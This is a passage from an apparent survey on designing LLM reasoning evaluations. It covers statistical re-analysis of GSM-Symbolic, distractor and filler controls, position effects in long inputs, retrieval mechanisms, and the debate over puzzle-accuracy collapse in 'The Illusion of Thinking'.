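P is the probability of a right answer, and V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The term u_q is the difficulty of question q, which the original shares with its 50 new versions. The model treats these difficulties as random draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. The coefficient β measures the effect of using a new version when question difficulty is held fixed, and a negative β means the new versions are harder.

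To see how uncertain β was, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and kept all versions of each question together. They refitted the model to each of 2,000 such samples. If β is negative in nearly all of them, the drop is unlikely to depend on which questions happened to be in the test.

Only 8 of the 20 models, including Gemma 2 9B, showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. This count isn't corrected for running 20 tests, a problem discussed in the section on building a test. The other 12 models may also have been affected, because the test can easily miss a drop of a few points when each question has only one original version.

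The 2024 results also probably contain an error. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores on the new problems (25.6%, with the same standard deviation), although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. If someone copied one figure from the other, at least one of these drops is unreliable.

### Larger numbers and different prompts

Even a real drop needn't come from a failure of reasoning. Długosz and colleagues found that the new problems tend to have larger numbers than the originals. They measured each problem's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. For example, 44 and 58 give 3.4, while 440 and 580 give 5.4. When they added this load to the mixed-effects model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

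Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed arithmetic errors as an explanation because models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. If a solution has four calculations and any mistake spoils the answer, at most 95.7% of solutions can be right on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new problems. That difference would account for more than two points of the 7.9-point drop.

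To change values without changing difficulty, a tester should therefore replace each number with one that has the same number of digits. The addition results suggest matching the carries too.

Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models four other prompts. Two used reworded example solutions, one of which had separate headings for the given quantities, the goal and the solution. The other two asked for a short Python program, so a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of these prompts.

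The remaining three models behaved differently. Phi-2's drop persisted with both reworded prompts but disappeared with both program prompts, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it. Gemma 2B's drop persisted with the simple rewording but disappeared with the headings, so it may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. Phi-3.5-mini's drop persisted with only one program prompt, where it was barely significant (p = 0.0495).

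Llama 3 8B's drop was no longer significant with the reworded prompts, but this result is hard to interpret because the model did much worse overall with them and often gave no answer.

The re-evaluation covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and it omits NoOp and the versions with extra clauses. The statistical objection has little force against NoOp, because GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points on it, while the standard error with 100 questions would be at most about 5 points.

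### Crossing steps with distractors

GSM-IC and NoOp add one statement to problems of various depths. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark generated to test how depth and distractors combine. Each problem starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose edges show which quantities depend on which. One path through the graph is the solution. The distractors are extra quantities that may be calculated from those on the path but are never used to calculate them. A program then turns the graph into sentences about, for instance, the number of supermarkets on different campuses.

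The test problems cross two to five reasoning steps with 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems per condition. All arithmetic is modulo 5 (only the remainder after division by 5 counts), so large numbers can't cause the errors. At five steps, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 reduced Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

Step accuracy credits a solution only if every line is correct and uses only quantities already defined. GPT-4.1 scored 2% on this measure, but its accuracy on the final answers stayed relatively high.

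Yang and colleagues report that distractors do more harm in deeper problems. They describe the error rate as proportional to mᵟ, where m is the number of distractors, and give Grok-3-Beta an exponent δ of about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The five-step exponent doesn't fit the step accuracies above. It would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or 3.8, between 1 and 15 distractors, but the measured rate rises only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.13. The error rate may still rise faster with added distractors in deeper problems, as Yang and colleagues say, but the exponents are not good evidence of how much faster.

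GSM-Infinite (2025), another benchmark of generated problems, combines distractors with long contexts. Yang and colleagues write that GSM-DC differs from GSM-Infinite because it explicitly controls the distractors in the graph.

### Distraction or length

A problem with 15 distractors is also longer than a problem with one, so a model might do worse because of the length rather than the distractors. To separate these explanations, the tester can run a neutral-filler control, which replaces the distractors with text of the same length that can't mislead the model, and check whether accuracy still falls.

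The logic benchmark *QMFOL* includes such a control for the model most affected by distractors, Qwen3-32B. The distractors are extra rules that share terms with the real ones but don't change the answer. Twenty of them add about 600 tokens.

| Version of the problem | Qwen3-32B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No distractors | 76.7% |
| 600 tokens of filler | 75.7% |
| 20 distractor rules | 50.4% |

Length accounts for about one point of the drop, and the content of the distractor rules accounts for most of the other 25. The control is imperfect because the filler was a block of placeholder text at the end, whereas the distractor rules were shuffled among the real ones, so some of the difference could come from breaking up the real rules. Scattering neutral sentences among the real rules would make a fairer comparison.

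The same benchmark shows how far the effect had shrunk in the best models of early 2026.

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractor rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 54.7% |

GPT-5.4 lost 13 points with reasoning off but less than two with high reasoning effort, so a test of distraction has to fix the reasoning setting. These results come from logic problems and don't carry over directly to arithmetic, but given them, we can't safely assume that the NoOp drops of 2024 still apply to leading models.

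### Similar distractors and scrambled sentences

In GSM-IC, on-topic distractor sentences did more harm than off-topic ones. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) studied distractor similarity while holding the number of distractors fixed in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. Each prompt in their benchmark, CogLoadBench, contains several problems of the same type, and the model has to answer only one. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

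In the arithmetic part, similar distractors (problems on the same topic that needed a different operation) lowered accuracy more than dissimilar ones. Similarity made no such difference in a task about chains of events, where the names in the question identified the right chain. Whether a distractor misleads therefore depends on what else in the prompt distinguishes it from the relevant material.

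The order of the sentences mattered even more. Gupta and colleagues kept every sentence and changed only the arrangement.

| Arrangement of the arithmetic problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each problem in order | 89.5% |
| Sentences shuffled within each problem | 76.3% |
| Sentences shuffled across all the problems | 55.1% |

All three versions are equally long, so the test needs no filler control. But shuffling the sentences can change the answer to some problems. Someone who doubles their money and then spends $2 ends up with more than someone who spends $2 and then doubles what is left. A tester should shuffle only problems where the order of events makes no difference or where the sentences state it.

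These results concern the order of the whole text. The next section covers how accuracy depends on where a single needed fact appears.

### A few hard decoys

If only some distractors are misleading, their total number is a poor measure of difficulty. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested this with questions about documents. They kept the context at a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the share of hard distractors, passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer. They filled the rest with random passages or a few repeated sentences about grass and sky.

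The first hard distractors often caused most of the loss of accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, the first 10% of them caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if each did equal harm.

Gao and colleagues explain this by the way attention works. A Transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens, in proportion to weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate that a hard-distractor token had about 340 times the weight of a token in the repeated sentences. If a context of only easy material has a total weight of 1, a context with a share p of hard distractors has

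(1 − p) + 340p.

That is 34.9 at 10% and 340 at 100%, so the competition for attention grows by a factor of about 35 over the first tenth and by a factor of less than 10 over the rest.

Length also mattered here, unlike in *QMFOL*. When Gao and colleagues shortened contexts from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by about the same amount whether they removed hard or random passages. A filler control that shows no effect at 600 extra tokens doesn't rule out an effect at 100,000.

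Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, report an even steeper fall. They hid a sentence containing a secret code among 50 others, some of which were decoys with the same wording but a different number, and asked Gemma 3 4B for the code. As the experiment is described, nothing distinguishes the true sentence from the k decoys, so even a perfect reader could only guess, with a 1/(k + 1) chance of being right.

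| Decoys among the 50 distractors | Gemma's accuracy (15 trials each) | Guessing among the codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

These decoys make the right answer impossible to determine, so they aren't distractors in the sense used here. Guessing explains the results about as well as distraction does.

Another experiment in the same paper doesn't have this flaw. Each context has 300 records, and the question names the fictional character whose record is needed. When the other records were unrelated, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly. When all the records had the same format but concerned different characters, GPT-4.1 scored 96.7% and Claude scored 88.9%. The drop was statistically significant only for Claude, which had only 36 usable answers in that condition.

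The document results suggest counting hard distractors separately from filler and testing closely spaced distractor counts at the low end, such as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A test with only 0, 10 and 20 would miss the steepest part of the curve. Whether arithmetic problems show the same curve remains to be tested.

### One problem in five versions

The invented problem below combines these controls. The base text is "Mia picks 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many apples does Mia have?" Each added sentence has ten words and goes just before the question.

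| Version | Added sentence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 36 |
| Filler | The orchard lies in a quiet valley beside a river. | 36 |
| Irrelevant number | The bus to the orchard has 8 seats for passengers. | 36 |
| Heuristic-matched | On Tuesday, 8 of the apples are smaller than usual. | 36 |
| Relevant | On Tuesday, she gives 8 of the apples to friends. | 28 |

The heuristic-matched sentence tests for the rule "subtract a number that describes part of the total", which would explain the kiwi errors. A model following this rule would answer 28, so the tester can count how often a model gives that answer as well as how often it is wrong overall.

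Each comparison between versions tests something different:

- **Clean and filler:** whether extra text alone lowers accuracy.
- **Filler and irrelevant number:** whether an unused number does harm, with length held constant.
- **Irrelevant number and heuristic-matched:** whether the harm depends on the number seeming to belong in the calculation.
- **Heuristic-matched and relevant:** whether the model can tell a sentence that changes the total from a similar one that doesn't.

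The relevant version is needed because a model could pass all the others by ignoring whatever comes just before the question. It serves the same purpose as the half of HANS where the heuristics give the right answer. The next table shows how four rules would score on many problems like this one if each were followed without error.

| Rule | Clean | Filler | Irrelevant number | Heuristic-matched | Relevant |
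|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use every number | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Subtract any stated part of the total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ignore the sentence before the question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Testing for other heuristics requires different distractors. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) uses distractors aimed at word overlap, position and negation. A distractor for word overlap could be "Mia's sister picks 8 apples", which repeats most of the important words. One for negation could be "Mia does not give away 8 apples". The tester can check for a position rule by moving the same sentence to the start of the problem. GSM-IC couldn't detect such a rule because its added sentence always came just before the question.

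As in GSM-Symbolic, the five versions of a problem are not independent items. A tester with 200 base problems has 1,000 items but only 200 separate questions. The mixed model that Długosz and colleagues used also works for this design, with β replaced by four coefficients, one for each added sentence, and with one difficulty term per base problem.

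## Long inputs: where the needed fact is placed

In the word problems, all the relevant sentences were close to the question. In a long input, the needed fact may be thousands of words away, and a model may find it reliably in some positions but not in others.

### The U-shaped curve

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this by moving one passage through a list. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. Each list also included 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the passages a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for lists of 20 passages. The last two columns give accuracy when models saw no passages or only the one with the answer.

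| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean | No passages | Right one only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 57.8 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 76.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the passage containing the answer was near the start or end of the input, and with that passage in 10th place it did worse than with no passages at all. LongChat and Claude 1.3 had almost the same mean accuracy across positions, but LongChat's accuracy varied by 16 points depending on where the passage was, and Claude 1.3's by only 4.

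These scores don't show how often a model used the passage, because GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half of the questions from memory. Liu and colleagues therefore added a task that memory can't help with. The input is a list of up to 300 pairs of random strings, and the model has to return the string paired with a given key. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo for longer inputs fell to 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in the list, but it got everything right when the key came before the list as well as after it. This kind of model processes text from left to right, so if the key comes only at the end, the model processes the list before it has the key. Putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages made little difference.

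The U-shaped pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. But it isn't universal, because the smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the list, while the two larger ones favoured both ends. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, reports that models generally did best with recent text, and that for long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. A tester therefore can't assume where the weak positions are.

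### Linked facts and missing word matches

The most common test of long inputs is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. A model can do well on this test with a simple partial heuristic, finding where the text repeats words from the question and copying what comes next.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes this heuristic less useful. It has 13 tasks, some with several similar needles. In one task, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345. Searching for the number finds only X1, so the model has to follow the links to find the other names, as in the variable-tracing programs.

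Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models, all advertised for inputs of at least 32,000 tokens. Most were almost perfect on the plain needle test, but only about half did acceptably on RULER at 32,000 tokens. A model did acceptably if its average over the 13 tasks was higher than the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model, at 4,000 tokens. They call the greatest length at which a model meets this standard its effective length. Because the standard uses an average, a model can have a long effective length and still fail at one of the tasks.

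Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed the words shared by the question and the needed fact. In an invented example, the text contains "Yara lives beside the Eiffel Tower" and the question is "Which character has been to Paris?" Searching the text for "Paris" finds nothing, so the model has to know where the Eiffel Tower is. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

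The benchmark puts the fact at 26 evenly spaced places and words it in two orders, with the character named first or last. In a further comparison, the fact stays within the last 2,000 tokens however long the text is. This separates the effect of length from the effect of distance from the question, because a fact halfway through a longer text is also farther away.

Small models still do badly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a question-answering task in the same comparison, the model's score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4% over that range.

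### Position effects in models of 2026

In leading models, the original effect has almost disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents and the same five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance, especially since each gap compares the highest and lowest of five scores. Scores varied even less with position when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

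However, the new test is easier than the 2023 one. Li and colleagues chose their distractors at random, while Liu and colleagues used the most relevant passages that a search system could find. With random distractors, a model can often identify the right document by the words it shares with the question. Liu and colleagues also tried random distractors and found higher accuracy, although accuracy still dropped when the right document was in the middle of the input.

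Harder distractors still produce large position effects. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places a GSM8K problem at the end or in the middle of a long text and varies the surrounding text. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash is from the paper's first set of models, and the other four are newer.

| Model | Among solved problems: end / middle | Among unanswered problems: end / middle |
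|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 / 84 | 98 / 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98 / 90 | 100 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 / 98 | 100 / 68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96 / 98 | 98 / 78 |

Each score is based on only 50 problems, so differences of about ten points may be chance, but the drops in the last column are too large for that. When the surrounding text was ordinary prose, the five older models did about equally well in both places at this length. At 64,000 tokens, however, one of them (Qwen 2.5-7B) scored 30 points lower in the middle even with ordinary prose.

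The failures that occur when the target is placed among unanswered problems may have little to do with finding it. A model that tends to answer the last question it reads would also fail when the target is in the middle. Consistent with this, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models in the study to within 4 points of their usual scores, while adding one in the middle usually helped less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from the other questions could explain the results. A test of position should therefore make clear which question the model has to answer.

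### Three ways to find Ann

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models retrieve a fact from a list of similar ones. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model could find the answer in three ways:

- **By position.** Pie is in the second clause, so the model returns the name in the second clause.
- **By the paired word.** The model looks for the name that is linked to "pie".
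- **By a direct pointer.** When the model reads "pie", it stores a pointer back to "Ann" there. The question leads it to "pie", and it follows the pointer.

A model that reads from left to right needs the third way for this question. When the model processes "Ann", it hasn't yet reached "pie", so it can't label "Ann" with the word "pie". The question "What does Ann love?" doesn't have this problem, because "pie" comes after "Ann", so the model can label "pie" with her name.

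On an ordinary input all three ways lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a causal intervention with two inputs:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Altered:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers ran the model on the altered input and recorded its internal activity at the last token, just before it retrieves the answer. They then copied that activity into the run on the original input, so the model has to complete the original using information about a different question.

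| The copied activity carries | Answer found in the original |
|---|---|
| the position "second clause" | jam |
| the name "Ann" | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The model could answer "pie" because the copied activity contains a pointer or because it contains the finished answer. To distinguish these, the researchers changed the altered input so that Ann loves cod, which isn't in the original input. If they had copied a finished answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it didn't. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activity from one layer later, after retrieval.

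### How the three combine

In a list of 20 groups of words, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of its answers. The paired word and the pointer accounted for many of the others, and most of the rest came from groups near the one that position indicated.

The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The study covers ten tasks, such as identifying which person played which instrument, but only two of the models ran on all ten. The other seven ran on two.

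Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. If the copied activity indicates group p by position, group l by the paired word and group r by the pointer, the score of group i is

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ depends on p and is larger in the middle of the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_L and w_R also vary with the group. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

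The table shows how closely versions of this formula matched Gemma 2 2B's probabilities for the 20 groups, where 100% means the two sets of probabilities are identical. Each group here has three members (a person, a kind of music and an instrument).

| Version | Question asks for the first member | Question asks for the last member |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 95% | 94% |
| Without the paired word | 94% | 75% |
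| Without the pointer | 69% | 92% |
| Position only, with no blur | 42% | 45% |
| All groups equally likely | 44% | 49% |

The full formula reaches 95% agreement, averaged over the three members. Each set of probabilities is an average over 150 interventions, so this figure is not the share of individual answers the formula predicts. Exact position alone does worse than treating all the groups as equally likely, and the pointer matters mainly when the answer comes first in its group.

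The 20% figure describes cases where the intervention made the three mechanisms disagree, so it doesn't mean that the model is wrong 80% of the time in the middle. When the researchers made position indicate the same answer as the pointer or the paired word, the model consistently gave that answer.

### Designing the list

Earlier studies with only two or three groups had concluded that models retrieve by position. The positional signal is still sharp in such a short list, so a model that used only position would get every item right, and the test could not distinguish it from a model with a more general method. Longer lists can separate the two because the signal blurs in the middle, where a model that relies on position alone starts to make errors.

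Adding groups also makes the input longer, so a tester has to vary the two separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with neutral sentences until they were as long as a list of 20. The results changed little, which shows that the number of groups mattered more than length over this range. With 10,000 tokens of padding, however, the paired word had less influence, and positional information almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

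A tester could therefore write lists of 3, 10 and 20 pairs and pad each to both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The filler should contain no people or foods, since those would add possible answers.

The target should appear equally often at every position in the list. If Liu and colleagues had always put the right passage first, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have scored 75.8%, and they would have missed a 22-point drop at other positions. Testing only the two ends would have shown a drop of about 13 points and missed the lower scores in between. Zhang and colleagues examined 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that controls position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks.

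Half of the questions at each place should ask for the earlier member of the pair ("Who loves pie?") and half for the later one ("What does Ann love?"). If all the questions ask for the later one, a model with a faulty pointer can pass. With 20 pairs, this gives 40 cells. Scoring the two kinds of question separately shows whether low accuracy at a place occurs for both.

### Near misses and scattered errors

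A model with a sound lookup procedure might still show position effects if it makes more random errors when the fact is in the middle, much as the flip-flop Transformers usually retrieved the right digit but sometimes slipped. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It derives a U-shaped bias from the Transformer's structure before any training, so the bias needn't be a learned rule. The paper calls the effect inevitable, but the nearly flat accuracy curves of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 show that a large drop in accuracy is not.

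A curve of accuracy by position can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a dip in the middle. The wrong answers are more informative. Suppose the list has 20 pairs and the target is the 10th.

| Cause of the errors | Where the wrong answers come from |
|---|---|
| A blurred sense of position | mostly the 9th and 11th pairs, then the 8th and 12th |
| Slips unrelated to position | all 19 other pairs about equally |
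| A preference for recent text | the last few pairs |
| Answering from memory, or in the wrong format | outside the list |

If the slips are unrelated to position, 2 in 19 wrong answers (about 11%) should come from the two neighbouring pairs, or about three out of 30 errors. Ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 1,500 such tests, so a tester can distinguish the first two causes with a modest number of errors. The tester has to record which pair each wrong answer came from and shuffle the pairs between items so that neighbours aren't similar for some other reason.

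Published results rarely show which item a wrong answer came from, though Zhang and colleagues come close. In their first five models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, so the models were often solving the wrong problem. At the end, the figure was 22%, and they attribute most of those matches to coincidence between small whole numbers. The figures don't show whether the matching problem was next to the target or last in the text, which would point to different causes. Errors that don't come from another item in the list matter too. When the key was at the start of a list of 140 pairs, LongChat tended to write a program for finding the value instead of giving it, which lowers accuracy at that position even if the model can locate the pair.

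Near misses alone don't prove that a model retrieves by position, because it could find the right clause by its words and then copy from the clause next to it. The interventions in *Mixing Mechanisms* are better evidence because they moved the position signal away from the target. The stray answers then clustered around the position copied from the altered input. When the researchers also removed the word that the pointer or the paired-word mechanism needed, the model relied on position, and its answers scattered around that position in the list.

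The objection is therefore partly right for these models. The positional signal is noisy, but the other two mechanisms usually correct for the noise. A model with only the positional signal would be following a partial heuristic, reliable near the ends of a long list but unreliable in between.

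## Puzzles of growing size: telling a missing ability from a poor attempt

In long lists, a noisy signal misled models only at some positions, but in a task with hundreds of steps, even rare slips can spoil almost every answer. Accuracy can then fall nearly to zero even though the model follows a correct procedure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Apple, reported a similar collapse in accuracy, and researchers argued over whether such slips had caused it.

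### Four puzzles and a collapse

The team tested reasoning models on four puzzles, each with a size N that a tester can raise without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap N red and N blue pieces along a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one piece of the other colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
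| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks from two piles into one in a given order, moving only the top block of a pile | roughly proportional to N |

The models had to list every move. A simulator then ran the moves, and an answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens.

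Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. On Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Their first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require.

Claude almost always solved Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but failed River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves), making a mistake by about move 4. The models did no better on Hanoi or Checkers Jumping when the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

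### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The most prominent reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes 82,000, which is over the limit. Lawsen quotes a model that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". A scorer who marks such an answer wrong records an inability to continue, although the model stopped to keep its answer short.

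The limit itself can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write. But in the answers that Shojaee and colleagues examined, the models made wrong moves long before the end, which stopping early doesn't explain.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. With ten runs per size, it still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length isn't the whole explanation.

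Lawsen also pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet the original test marked models wrong for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles. They note that the models had already failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two, which is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with boats for two or four, even with 100 pairs, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. However, solving 100 pairs with a boat for four needs no search, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. Every actor stays with the right agent, and all 100 pairs are across after 197 trips. This partial heuristic works for any number of pairs, but it fails with a boat for three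 because two pairs no longer fit. A test of River Crossing therefore needs cells for boat size as well as for the number of pairs.

Lawsen's remaining argument is about the form of the answer. When asked for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. The result is still good evidence that the models could state a general algorithm for Hanoi, perhaps from memory, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. It isn't evidence that they could carry it out, because a computer would make the moves. Shojaee and colleagues kept tools out of their test for this reason.

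### How small errors add up

Suppose a model follows a correct procedure, gets each step right with probability p regardless of what came before, and never repairs an error. Its chance of getting all k steps right is p^k. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, so a model that errs on average once in a thousand moves solves it with probability 0.999^1023, or about 0.36.

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
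|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves (and adds one), which roughly squares the fraction of puzzles a model solves. A model can therefore go from solving most puzzles to solving almost none with about four more disks, even if its procedure stays the same.

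Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p.

For s = 0.5, H is 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at p = 0.999 and about 6,930 at p = 0.9999. Making errors ten times rarer allows tasks ten times as long, but on Hanoi this adds only about three disks.

The steepness of a decline is therefore a poor guide to its cause. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) assume that a model with a real algorithm would decline gradually and that a sudden collapse indicates heuristics. But they also use p^k to explain why accuracy on Hanoi should collapse sharply.

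Shojaee and colleagues reject the explanation that long answers fail because models choose each token partly at random. They turned this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, and the model still collapsed at eight disks. But a model without randomness can also make mistakes, since its most probable move may be wrong. The early first errors are also compatible with a small chance of error on each move adding up over a long solution. At an error rate of 1% per move, the first wrong move comes after about 100 moves on average, a tenth of the way through a ten-disk solution, which is roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found it.

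The error rate per move seems to have been higher on larger puzzles, though. At a constant 1% per move, Claude would have solved 73% of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten.

### Error rates that change along the way

One reason is that errors can cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total, so it didn't need to plan. When Qwen3-32B answered directly, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

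They then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected. When a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, its accuracy falls faster than p^k even if the model uses no heuristic.

Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks within one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

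Errors can also cluster at a few steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the best strategy in the prompt, gave a model one position and asked only for the next move. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step. On Checkers Jumping, error rates were near zero for most moves but above 50% for a few. o4-mini had these hard moves starting at 12 pieces per colour, and GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, had them at 15.

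Accuracy on whole puzzles can't distinguish the two patterns. Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces per colour takes 195 moves. A model that is 99.9% reliable on 194 of them and 30% reliable on the last one solves about 25% of the puzzles, and so does a model that is 99.3% reliable on every move.

A tester can tell a missing ability from a poor attempt by running the model several times from the position where it failed. If its errors are random and fairly rare, the right move will usually win a majority vote. If it makes the same wrong move more than half the time, adding votes makes that move more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé found that voting stopped helping at the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, whereas it works on Hanoi.

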